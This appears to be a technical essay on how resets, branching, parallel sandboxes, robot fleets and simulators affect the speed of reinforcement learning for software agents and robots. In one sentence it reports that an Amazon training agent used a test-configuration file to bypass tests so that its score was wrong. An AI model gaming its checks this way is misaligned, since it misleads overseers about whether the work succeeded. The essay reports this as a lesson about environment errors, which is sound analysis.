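
Branching reduces the total number of steps a batch needs, but not the time it takes. Eight separate attempts run in parallel finish after 120 steps, and so do eight branches, because none of them can start until the shared 100 steps are done. The wait gets shorter only if the trainer reuses the snapshot in later rounds, which then take 20 steps each. In those rounds, the policy practises from a state that an older version of it reached and that the current version may no longer reach on its own.

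The saving can also disappear if the branches start in unhelpful places. Zhao and colleagues compared training methods on the household tasks in ALFWorld and counted the tokens each used before reaching its best score. A method that branched at random points used 24–41% more tokens than training on independent attempts, depending on model size. Their own method used about 15% fewer. It starts a branch when the model reaches a state that a successful attempt also passed through, but is about to take a different action. In the branch, the model is given the successful attempt's action and then continues unaided.

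Starting attempts from the same position can also make feedback less noisy. When training compares attempts in a group, much of the difference between them may come from early luck. Suppose half of all attempts reach a good position, from which 80% succeed, and half reach a bad one, from which 20% succeed. Even a sensible action from the bad position will usually look like a failure. Comparing only attempts that branch from the same position removes this early difference.

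He and colleagues work out the size of the effect with a standard identity. If R is the result of an attempt, s the state at the branch and V(s) the average result from that state, then

Var(R) = E[Var(R | s)] + Var(V(s)).

The last term is the variance that arises before the branch, and branching removes it. In the example, the total variance is 0.25, with 0.09 arising before the branch and 0.16 after it, so branching removes 36% of the total. A later branch removes more, but comparisons at a late branch can't help the learner choose between earlier actions.

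In experiments, branching raised the success rate on real program repairs from 24.0% to 29.8%. Training with branching needed about 38% fewer updates to reach the final score of training on independent attempts, and snapshots added between 0.6% and 4.2% to the time spent on attempts. The choice of branch point also mattered. On a simulated shopping site, the success rate was 67.8% with branching where the model was least certain, 64.5% with branching at random points, and 62.4% without branching. Branching where the model was most confident gave 60.8%, because the branches were nearly identical.

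### Finding the step that mattered

A single result at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which actions caused it. In robotics, trainers usually have to rely on a prediction to judge this, such as the output of π∗0.6's value function. If a digital task can be reset exactly, the trainer can test an action directly by going back to that point, changing the action and running the attempt to the end several times.

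Chen and colleagues compared rerunning the task with training a network to predict the results, using a two-agent team that solves mathematics problems. Their reference ranked alternative messages by running each one to the end 16 times. A ranking from only four runs per message had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two 16-run rankings. The network, trained on the same runs, reached only 0.29. Each rerun covers only the part of the task after the changed message, but the number of reruns still grows with the number of messages the trainer wants to judge.

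Rerunning only from states where a better action is available would take fewer samples. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as improvable if some available action would raise the expected reward by at least a set amount, τ. If p is the share of visited states that are improvable, a reset to a random visited state finds one with probability p, and reruns from the other states provide little information. The possible gain, averaged over all states, therefore shrinks from τ to about τp. The number of samples needed to measure a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, so random resets need about 1/p² times as many samples as resets aimed at improvable states, or about 100 times as many if one state in ten is improvable.

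The theorem assumes an oracle that always correctly identifies whether a state is improvable. The learner has to consult the oracle about 1/p times to find one improvable state, and the theorem assumes these checks use few resources. It also covers only a single policy update, so it does not show that a whole training run would be 100 times shorter.

In practice, Samanta and colleagues replaced the oracle with the model. After a wrong answer, the model rereads its reasoning and identifies the first mistaken step, and training then samples several new continuations from the point just before that step. On 383 programming problems, this method reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than training with random resets or none, and ended with a higher pass rate. Random resets were no better than no resets. Training and evaluation used the same problems with different tests, so this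 result is weak evidence about performance on new problems.

The model was only moderately good at finding its mistakes. Judged against Claude Opus 4.5, about half of its chosen restart points came before the first error. Groups of four continuations from these points produced a correct answer 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the restart point came too late and kept the error. These resets only shortened the model's written reasoning. On a task with files and running programs, the trainer would have to restore those as well.

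### What resets make learnable

Resets can also change which problems a learner can solve with a manageable number of attempts. Mhammedi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a learner that can return to any state it has already visited. They make two assumptions:

- The learner starts with a set of candidate functions, and one of them correctly gives the highest reward still obtainable after each action in each state.
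- The situations that different policies reach overlap enough for one fixed mix of states and actions to cover them all. No policy meets any situation more than C times as often as it appears in the mix.

Under these assumptions, the learner can get within ε of the best possible reward with a number of attempts that grows no faster than

H⁵ × C² × log(N/δ) / ε⁴,

apart from constants and smaller factors. H is the number of steps in the task, N the number of candidate functions and δ the accepted probability of failure. The number of possible states does not appear, so the result can apply even when there are infinitely many, as with camera images whose background keeps changing in irrelevant ways. The formula is a guarantee for the worst case, and it grows quickly with length. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 32.

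When a candidate function predicts a high reward but the next state turns out badly, the prediction may be wrong or the outcome may have been unusual. Resets help the learner tell which, because it can repeat the same action from the same state many times and average the results. Earlier methods without resets needed a stronger assumption about the candidate functions. Mhammedi and colleagues suspect that their two assumptions are not enough without resets, but have not proved it.

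The paper's algorithm shows what is possible but would take too much computation to use. The paper also gives a more practical algorithm, which needs stronger assumptions. The trained policy from the main theorem can run without resets, so the learner needs them only during training.

Resets cannot always make up for what a learner lacks at the start. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has a set of candidate policies but no candidate functions for estimating how good a state is. They prove that such a learner can need an unmanageable number of attempts even if the best policy is in its set and the learner can return to every state it has seen. For a class of problems with a simple hidden structure, they show that learning becomes manageable if the learner can also start from a supplied range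 of states that covers the task well, including states it has not yet reached itself.

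## How many attempts can run at once?

A trainer can copy a digital task as well as reset it, so running more attempts at once mostly takes more computers. In robotics, each extra simultaneous attempt needs another robot, another set of objects and usually some of a person's time. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has run about 380,000 sandboxes at once, while one of the largest published experiments in robot practice used 96 robots.

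### Fitting 380,000 sandboxes on 160 machines

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system DeepSeek uses to train and test its agents. DeepSeek runs several units of this system, each with about 160 servers. On a typical day, one unit runs about 3 million sandboxes. At its busiest, it has about 380,000 open at once and creates more than 5,000 a second. The usual number open is much lower. If a sandbox lasted half an hour on average, 3 million a day would mean about 62,500 open at a time. Demand comes in bursts because a single job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once.

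The servers in a unit have about 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory. At the peak, that is one core for every 13 sandboxes and about 660 megabytes of memory per sandbox. This is enough because a sandbox is idle most of the time. The agent's language model runs on separate graphics processors, and the sandbox waits while the model works out the next action, runs the command, often for only a moment, and then waits again. Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes in Amazon's Sandman system spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor time they requested.

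DSec therefore allocates far more processor time to a server's sandboxes than the server has. One server has held 3,200 containers (sandboxes that share an operating system's core) or 800 microVMs (small virtual machines with stronger isolation). Memory is harder to share this way because an idle sandbox still keeps its files and running programs in memory. Half of the containers last more than 17 minutes, and at least one in a hundred lasts over three hours. In one test, letting microVMs on the same server share one copy of the files they read cut peak memory use by 40%.

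Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026, about as many as one DSec unit handles in a day. An attempt normally uses one sandbox for the work and another for grading, so there were probably about half as many attempts. Amazon ran at most 11,858 sandboxes at once, and those were very small. It packs sandboxes less tightly than DeepSeek does because it reserves everything a sandbox requests. One type of server with 96 virtual processors therefore holds only 21 sandboxes with 8 gigabytes of memory each. In a sample, sandboxes used 10.5% of their reserved processor time and 1.9% of their reserved memory. This waste adds little to the total cost, because most of the money goes on graphics processors.

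Other developers have published less. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a coding company, each cluster in its system can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and start more than 500 a second. Cursor trained its Composer 2 model on several of these clusters but doesn't say how many attempts ran at once, and the system also runs its customers' agents. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a limit of 10,000 parallel sandboxes for agents that search the web or operate phones, desktop computers and browsers.

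### Ninety-six robots

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), up to 96 two-armed robots practised the same task and pooled what they learned. They started with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections, and received no more of either during practice. After each attempt, a person marked it as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

The policy is trained to imitate only the successful attempts, and the failures determine which parts of those successes it practices most. The system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before a failed attempt ended, finds the most similar moments in successful attempts, and trains the policy more often on what the robots did there. For example, if robots keep fumbling the phone charger, the policy gets extra training on attempts in which a robot placed it correctly.

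The team used 16 robots each for arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt and charging a phone, 32 for assembling a stool, and 96 for packing a phone and its accessories in a box. It tested each final policy 120 times on two robots not used in training, and success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. Practice raised the success rate for phone packing from 79.2% to 98.3% and for phone charging from 60% to 97.5%. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded at phone packing 75% of the time.

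Each robot practised for the same length of time, regardless of fleet size. Phone packing reached 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96, but with only eight, practice made the policy worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may produce too few kinds of success to match the failures it meets. Larger fleets also made more attempts in total, so we can't tell from these results how much of the benefit came from having more robots and how much from more practice.

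In one day, the 96 robots made 9,834 packing attempts, with a median length of 3.2 minutes. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, counting faults that began together as one. Of 30 separate incidents, 19 began with a computer or network problem and nine with the robot's own hardware, such as a joint, battery or sensor. The other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time.

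Ordinary pauses reduced the number of robots running at once much more than faults did. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out an attempt at any moment. Faults explain only about one of the other 31, and most of the rest were between attempts, for instance waiting for a person to reset the scene. The whole fleet also stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

These pauses varied so much that letting robots work at their own pace greatly increased the number of attempts. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's record as if every policy update had to wait for all the robots to finish an attempt, and found that the fleet would have made only a third as many.

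In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy for several tasks at once on a smaller fleet of 16 robots. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, coolers and freezers, three made tea, three made fruit juice, three made cocktails and three packed shoes. People took over when a robot needed correcting. Four hours of training produced about 60 robot-hours of practice, out of a possible 64.

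The average score across eight tasks reached 95%. On the four longer tasks, which took three to five minutes, the score rose from 79% before the practice to 91% afterwards. The score for these longer tasks gives partial credit for each step, so it isn't a plain success rate.

### Copying the policy, the body and the world

To run more attempts, a trainer needs more copies of the policy, of the body that carries out its actions, and of the world in which it acts. The policy is a file, so it is easy to copy in both fields. Cursor sent each new version of Composer 2 to computers in the United States and Europe by uploading only the changes, a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues sent an updated policy to all 16 robots every 50 training steps. In the 96-robot fleet, the policy ran on remote servers that received the robots' camera images and sent back movement commands.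 Robots can therefore share what one of them learns almost as easily as software agents can.

Robots are harder to copy than software, because even robots of the same model differ in their hardware and calibration. For this reason, Yu and colleagues tested their policies on robots that had not been used for practice. When they had a policy practice with human corrections on a single robot, it could end up worse on the three harder tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations. They suspect it had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

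The programs through which a software agent acts can be copied exactly, but the copies may still run at different speeds on a crowded server. This matters for tasks such as games with a time limit for each move. In DeepSeek's tests, competition between sandboxes for the same processor core slowed such tasks by 45%. Giving these tasks priority reduced the slowdown to 17%.

Each packing robot also needs its own table, phone, charger, cable, manual, case and box, and someone has to unpack the box after every attempt. DeepSeek stores its task environments as files, and in one week its containers used more than 100,000 different workspaces, each with the code and software for a task.

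Digital attempts can share stored data and running software. In the container images that Huang and colleagues sampled, programs read only 4–13% of the stored data, so DSec fetches data from shared storage only when a program needs it. In *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), agents that operate websites or desktop programs use the same running copy of the software, while the system keeps a separate record of whatever each attempt can change. This reduced the memory needed per attempt to about a ninth and let the same system complete up to 6.2 times as many attempts in a given time.

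### Machine failures instead of wear

Digital attempts don't wear down gears, but the computers that run them do fail, sometimes because of something an agent did. One DeepSeek agent searched every file on its machine, including special files that expose the operating system's internal state, and crashed the system. Another ran a command that prints the same line forever and filled tens of gigabytes of storage.

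A single digital failure can affect far more attempts than a robot's broken joint, because thousands of sandboxes may share a server and every server may rely on the same service. In one group of training runs on Amazon's cluster, 99.5% of the failures to obtain a sandbox were caused by problems reaching the service that checks each request for a new one. In another group, only 69.5% of recorded starts obtained a sandbox, although each retry counts as a new start.

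Digital work can often survive a failure because it can resume from a saved state on another machine. DeepSeek routinely interrupts training jobs so that other jobs can use the graphics processors. The program that directs each agent used to run inside the training job, so an interruption stopped it, and DeepSeek had to recover its progress from a log of commands. That program now runs separately. When training stops, DSec pauses the sandboxes and frees most of their memory, and the attempts continue when training resumes. Cursor saves attempts partway through and keeps spare machines ready. Its training job continued through partial and complete outages of the services that supplied sandboxes and ran the model.

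Each attempt occupies one robot and one table. If a robot fails with the phone half packed, Yu and colleagues' system discards the attempt, restarts that robot's control program and waits for someone to reset the scene. The immediate loss is at most one attempt. But worn joints need repair or replacement, and one day of operation is too short to show how much maintenance a fleet would need over months of practice.

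### 100,000 half-hour attempts

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 attempts at a half-hour task, which add up to 50,000 hours of work. How long they take to finish depends on how many can run at once.

| Set-up | Attempts at once | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 96 robots, working without pause | 96 | 22 days |
| The same fleet, with 65 robots active on average | 65 | 32 days |
| One of Amazon's 16-processor training runs | 128 | 16 days |
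| Amazon's busiest group of training runs | 1,728 | 29 hours |
| 380,000 sandboxes, if the model can keep up | 100,000 | Half an hour |

The second row is still based on robots running day and night. The 96-robot fleet ran for just under seven hours on the day of the study, so 32 days of continuous practice would take about 112 days at that rate. Half-hour attempts would need fewer resets per hour than three-minute ones, so the number of days might be somewhat lower.

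The digital setups in the table differ mainly in how fast they can run the language model. In one set of Amazon's experiments, each training run used 16 graphics processors and kept 128 attempts running at once. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would take 16 days, only slightly less than on 96 robots running nonstop. Eight of the 16 processors generated the agents' actions, or one for every 16 attempts. At that ratio, running all 100,000 attempts at once would require 6,250 processors for the agents alone, about seven times as many as the largest job on Sandman used in total. A different model might need more or fewer, and Amazon did not test whether its processors could handle more than 128 attempts at once.

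Robots need graphics processors too. The 96-robot fleet had 48 of them, shared between choosing the robots' movements and training the policy. Running more attempts at once requires more processors for both digital tasks and robotics, but robotics also requires more robots, floor space and operators.

### Start-up delays

Before an attempt can begin, the trainer has to create its sandbox and load the task's software. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) measured these delays and the time the sandbox takes to carry out the agent's commands. All five authors work for Daytona, which supplies sandboxes.

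In a comparison of single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers managed across a cluster, and cloud virtual machines, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. Hosted sandboxes, the kind of product Daytona sells, had the shortest typical start-up time. When the task also involved downloading code and running tests, virtual machines took only about 1.9 times as long as hosted sandboxes.

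A fixed script of 150 commands took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest, excluding the language model's time. A million attempts would take 6,495 hours of machine time on the fastest system and 11,811 on the slowest. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the 5,316-hour difference in machine time. The 19-second difference per attempt matters when attempts last a minute or two, but it adds only about 1% to a half-hour attempt.

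Starting many sandboxes at once can cause longer delays. When Amazon requested 10,000 together, half were ready after 116 seconds and all of them after 308. At that pace, 100,000 would take 51 minutes to start, and if each attempt ran for half an hour, the last would end after about 80 minutes. DSec's peak rate of 5,000 a second would create 100,000 sandboxes in 20 seconds, but they would still need their files. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten servers, the whole workload took over an hour when each container had to download all its files before starting. Fetching files only as programs needed them cut this to about 35 minutes.

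### When extra attempts add little

Even if every attempt could start at the same time, the policy would usually learn less from the 100,000th than from the first. It learns nothing from a group of attempts at one problem if they all get the same score. If the policy succeeds once in a hundred tries, there is an 85% chance that all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail. In a group of 512, that chance is only 0.6%. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an earlier method, BroRL, that increased the group size from 16 to 512. But if the policy succeeds only once in a million tries, all 512 attempts will almost certainly fail.

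Once a group of attempts at the same problem includes both successes and failures, adding more attempts mainly makes the comparison between them more precise. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared groups of five and 64 attempts at school-level mathematics problems and found similar peak scores. The model learned more from each problem with groups of 64, but groups of five needed much less computation. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the computing budget and then levels off. On very hard problems, extra attempts gave the model little or nothing to learn from.

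There is also a limit to how many attempts are worth collecting before the policy changes. In the model that *Two Clocks* (2026) uses, the total number of attempts needed to reach a given level of performance is proportional to

1 + B/B*,

where B is the number of attempts used for each update and B* is the critical batch size. Dividing by B gives the number of updates needed, which is proportional to

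1/B + 1/B*.

When the number of attempts per update, B, is far below the critical size, B*, doubling B nearly halves the number of updates needed and adds few total attempts. Once B is far above B*, doubling it saves almost no updates and nearly doubles the total attempts. If B* is 1,000, going from 1,000 attempts per update to 100,000 would roughly halve the number of updates but require about 50 times as many attempts in total. B* also depends on the training settings. In *Two Clocks*, it is smaller at higher learning rates, which make each update change the policy more.

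A larger batch may still save time if it makes better use of the hardware. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* weighs the extra attempts against the gain in speed. If training with a larger batch takes 20% more attempts but the system processes them 50% faster, training takes a fifth less time. Once the extra attempts cancel out the gain in speed, more sandboxes won't help, because each round of half-hour attempts still takes half an hour.

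Large systems can use their capacity better by spreading it over different tasks. In a typical DeepSeek job, half of the container images served at most three sandboxes each. Creating that many tasks by hand would be impractical, so DeepSeek has agents build them in the same sandboxes. Robots get some unplanned variety because a flower stem swings a little differently each time and no two robots are quite alike.

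## Do robots with good simulators learn as fast as software agents?

A simulator removes most of the delay, damage and expense of practising with real robots. A program can instantly return a simulated arm to its starting pose, and a simulated fall breaks nothing. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that current simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. A robot with a simulator should learn about as fast as a software agent if learning speed depends only on how easily the environment can be copied and reset.

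Training in simulation has produced robots that walk over rough ground and drones that beat human racing champions, but it has done much less for robots that plug in cables or assemble furniture. Success may therefore depend on whether engineers can simulate a task accurately, rather than on whether the task is digital or physical.

### A copy and a model

A sandbox that runs real software is the same environment the agent will later work in. A physics simulator uses equations that engineers chose and numbers they measured or guessed. It returns a result for every action, even when the equations are wrong for that action.

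Let V_real(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns on the real robot, and V_sim(π) the average it earns in the simulator. Then

V_sim(π) = V_real(π) + e(π),

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Training looks for the highest V_sim, so it favours policies that really are good, but also policies whose results the simulator overstates. Suppose one policy would succeed 80% of the time in both places, and another would succeed 85% of the time in the simulator but 30% on the robot. Training picks the policy that does worse on the robot. With a faithful copy, e is close to zero for every policy and this can't happen.

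Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy trained in an imperfect simulator can still work on a real robot if it doesn't depend on the things the simulator gets wrong. But it is hard to tell in advance whether a policy depends on those errors, because the recordings used to check the simulator only cover what the robot has already done, while training produces new behaviour.

A fairly good simulator was accurate enough to train the four-legged ant robot to walk, but not to identify its fastest walking policy. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, or nearly three and a half years of practice in total. They then tested a small sample of these policies, ranging from slow to fast, on the real robot for ten minutes each. All of them made the robot walk in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation was only the sixth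 fastest on the robot.

### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is one of the main sources of error in simulation. Real materials deform under pressure, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate within a moment. To save computation, most simulators treat objects as rigid and reduce contact to a few points, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in reality. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on training robot hands to grasp by force, notes that simulators also simplify the shapes of surfaces.

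Motors cause further errors because gears have some play between their teeth, joints stick before they move, and commands take time to have an effect. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators rarely include the battery, although a drop in its voltage weakens every joint. Sensors also behave differently in simulation. A real depth camera loses data at the edges of objects, while many simulators just add the same random noise everywhere.

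*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) separates simulator errors in geometry, such as joint limits and camera positions, from errors in dynamics, such as friction, deformation and motor delay. Careful measurement can often reduce the errors in geometry. Errors in dynamics are much harder to remove because current simulators capture only part of what happens when a robot touches something.

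### How a policy exploits an error

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, give an unusually clear example. They built a soft robotic fish with one motor that bends its tail, and trained it to swim to a target in a simple simulator. The simulator calculates the force of the water from the tail's speed at that moment and ignores the wake. For a stroke of size A repeated f times a second, this gives

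thrust ∝ (A × 2πf)².

In the simulator, a tail that swings 20 degrees once a second produces the same thrust as one that trembles 2 degrees ten times a second. Real fish get their thrust from the swirling water that large strokes leave behind, so the two movements should not produce equal thrust in a pool.

When the policy controlled the motor directly, it settled on a rapid flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy reached the same speed with smaller, faster movements. Smoothing the commands pushed the frequency even higher.

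Maloney and colleagues solved the problem by limiting the policy to choosing the size, rhythm and direction of a regular stroke, which a separate program turns into motor commands. That program limits the frequency to the range the team had used to fit the water model, so the policy can't flutter. Without further training, the real fish came within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 trials with a still target and 5 of 8 with disturbances. The team never tried the fluttering policy on the real fish, so they have not confirmed that it would fail.

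Software agents exploit errors too, as when Amazon's agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. The agent's code changes were real and only the score was wrong, so engineers could correct the tests and rescore the same changes. When a simulator is wrong, it shows events that would not happen in reality, and engineers may need a real robot to discover the error.

Replacing the equations with a neural network doesn't remove the problem. Such a network, called a learned simulator, learns from recordings to predict the robot's next state. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested this approach for a four-legged robot, using a separate physics simulator in place of real hardware. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published model on data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted that simulator's behaviour better than the original model did, both one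 and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the original had produced policies that walked.

Short-range accuracy can mislead because each prediction becomes the input to the next, and training runs for 100 steps at a time. In another test, Singh removed 30% of a network's weights. The network kept 90% of its predictive skill one step ahead, but only 39% after 100 steps, or two seconds.

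### Varying the simulator's settings

Engineers can make a policy less dependent on any one version of the simulator by changing the settings from attempt to attempt. This is called domain randomisation. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all the settings,

E_ξ[V_sim(π, ξ)],

where ξ stands for randomly chosen values of friction, mass, delay and so on. A trick that works at only one level of friction earns little on average, so training moves away from it. For the fish, Maloney and colleagues varied the water coefficients by up to 20%, the tail's stiffness by 15% and the mass of the head and body by 5%. They also measured the sensors' noise on the real fish and rounded it up.

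Randomising a simulator's parameters can't add physics that its equations leave out. The simulated fish has no wake at any drag coefficient, so the policy also needed a cap on its frequency.

A policy that has to work in every setting may also do badly in some of them. In *Phys2Real* (2025), a robot moves a T-shaped block with a metal weight attached. When the weight was at the top of the block, a policy trained with randomised weight positions performed poorly. A policy given the block's true centre of mass succeeded 90.48% of the time. Outside the laboratory, a robot isn't told the centre of mass and has to work it out from how the object responds. One approach is to give the policy a record of its recent movements and commands, as *ReDex* (2026) does for a robot hand.

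Researchers disagree about how realistic the simulator should be. *Real-IKEA* (2026) argues that accurate contact and resistance are necessary for robust handling of objects, because they lead the policy to rely on an object's shape rather than on friction. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) argues that realistic constraints can stop a policy from exploring, and so from learning at all. A recent project on assembly tasks found that both effects can matter at different stages of training.

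### OmniReset

In that project, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to do jobs such as screwing a leg into a table. An untrained arm will almost never pick up the leg, carry it to the hole and screw it in by chance. Engineers usually help by designing rewards for each stage, arranging a series of increasingly difficult lessons or providing demonstrations. The team's method, OmniReset, instead starts simulated attempts from many different points in the task:

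- **Reaching:** the object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is elsewhere.
- **Near the object:** the gripper is close to one of 1,000 computed grasp points, either open or closed.
- **Grasped:** the gripper already holds the object in mid-air.
- **Near the goal:** the object is almost in place, such as a peg partly in its hole, with the gripper beside it.

A program generates all of these states. For those near the goal, it places the object in its final position and knocks it loose with small random forces. It then discards any state that is physically impossible. Training uses all four kinds of state throughout, without specifying how the policy should get from one to another.

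The policy first learns to finish the task from states near the goal. Once it can do that, the states that lead to them become valuable, and it gradually learns to succeed from further back without anyone having to design a curriculum. A real arm could hardly practise this way, since someone would have to place the table leg in its gripper thousands of times. The policy also starts from some states it has never reached by itself, which is the kind of access that Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari studied.

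Besides a reward for success, the policy still receives small rewards that guide it to bring the gripper near the object and the object near its goal. These rewards are the same for every task.

In simulation, OmniReset learned six tasks: screwing in a table leg, inserting a drawer, inserting a peg, stacking cubes, turning a block by pushing it against a wall, and placing a cupcake on a plate. Yin and colleagues compared it with three methods that each learned from 100 successful demonstrations. Those methods made some progress when the object always started within a 2-centimetre square, but struggled when it could start anywhere in a 40-by-30-centimetre area. OmniReset needed many simulated robots running at once. With fewer, it made progress from states near the goal but did not learn the whole task.

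### From simulation to a real arm

Yin and colleagues moved three of the tasks to a real arm. In simulation, the policy received the exact position of every object, but the real arm had only cameras. They therefore recorded 80,000 simulated attempts and trained a second policy to imitate them from images with 920 lighting conditions and 957 surface textures.

They also measured the real arm's joint friction and motor delay and adjusted the simulator to match, which cut the typical error in joint angles from about 7 degrees to less than 2. Policies that trained with realistic friction from the start often failed to learn, so the team began with no friction and increased it once a policy was succeeding.

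| Success rate | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, exact positions | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Simulation, cameras only | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Real arm, cameras only | 85% (35 of 41) | 56% (31 of 55) | 15% (8 of 52) |
| Real arm, first try | 22% | 44% | 6% |
| Real arm, trained only on 100 real demonstrations | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Success on the drawer task fell from 84% in simulation to 15% on the real robot. The policy had learned to flip the drawer over and push it into the cabinet, but the small errors that remained in the arm's movements often spoiled the flip.

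The arm seems to have done better on the peg and table-leg tasks in reality than in simulation, but the real test was lenient. The arm could keep trying, and an attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in. The success rate on these two tasks had already fallen by 40 to 50 percentage points within the simulation when cameras replaced exact positions, so errors in the simulated physics did not cause that drop.

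The team also made the real set-up more like the simulated one. They fixed the peg hole and the tabletop in place, put a bracket behind the drawer's cabinet, and left out attempts in which the robot tore the peg hole or tabletop loose. The results therefore reflect how the policies perform on a carefully prepared table, and a normal workshop would probably be harder.

Several learned tricks did not transfer well to the real arm. One policy dropped the peg above the hole and caught it at a better angle, which requires very precise timing. Turning the peg by pressing it against the back of the hole often failed because real contact differed slightly from simulated contact. Yin and colleagues trained several policies and kept the one that performed best when they added random errors to its movements. They found that this test predicted performance on the real arm well.

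### Walking, flying and handling objects

Robots have more room for error when moving around than when handling objects. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. They add that navigation doesn't require managing contact forces and that simulation transfers to it more reliably. A walking robot does touch the ground, but it can often correct a small slip with its next step.

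A racing drone doesn't touch any objects as it flies, so the main difficulty in simulating it is modelling the air. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a correction in which a neural network learns the forces that the standard equations miss in high-speed flight, and engineers add its predictions to the simulator.

Soft objects and clutter are much harder. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case. Robots had inserted rigid plugs with 100% success in one experiment, but a flexible cable twists and sags while the robot holds it. Robots had also demonstrated only parts of furniture assembly.

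Robots were further along with laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. Physical Intelligence's robots practised on real clothes, so we can't infer much from their success about whether simulated cloth is good enough.

For tasks that involve difficult contact, researchers often train a policy in simulation and then finish training it on real data. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) does this for tightening nuts and driving screws. A robot hand first learns the finger movements on a simplified simulated object. A person then operates the real robot with the help of those movements, and a final policy learns from the recordings, which include touch data that the simulation lacks. In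 *ReDex*, a person corrects the policy trained in simulation more directly, by pushing individual fingers of the real hand while the policy controls the rest. A new policy then learns from these corrections.

Robots already do some handling tasks well without such methods. Rivière and Denain report reliability above 99% for robots that pick items or unload boxes in warehouses, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. The errors hardly matter for some physical tasks, such as crossing a room, but a small error is enough to cause failure in others, such as flipping a drawer.

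Digital tasks also vary in how accurately they can be simulated. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* groups live web services with robots and power grids as real systems, and accepts resets as a valid training tool only if the application has an accurate simulator. A replica website or simulated customer is a model, and a policy can exploit its errors, as the fish exploited the missing wake. It is therefore better to divide tasks by whether engineers can copy the environment faithfully than by whether it is digital or physical. The two divisions still mostly coincide, because engineers can copy most software exactly but cannot copy any physical object completely.

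### Does the record of progress fit?

If this is right, AI should improve faster at tasks that engineers can copy accurately. The most relevant measurements come from METR, an evaluation organisation. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a human expert would need, and the agent usually takes less.

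Software agents have improved rapidly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that their time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a little over threefold growth per year. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the period since 2023, or roughly sevenfold growth per year.

METR also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, but at very different levels. In early figures from 2025, self-driving had roughly the same horizon as software, while the horizon for computer use (operating a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking) was about a hundred times shorter. *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that on a set of simple desktop tasks that typically took people just under two minutes, people succeeded about 73% of the time and the best AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40%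 of the time.

Agents were far worse at using a desktop than at coding, even though both are entirely digital and trainers can copy and reset a desktop almost as easily as a coding task. A simple division between digital and physical tasks therefore doesn't explain these results, and ease of copying doesn't fully explain them.

The comparison with self-driving also can't show whether the physical task improved more slowly, because METR's summary gives no separate growth rate for self-driving. The task lengths may not be comparable either, because METR counts a task as long only if it doesn't split easily into independent pieces, and much of an hour's driving consists of short, largely unrelated stretches.

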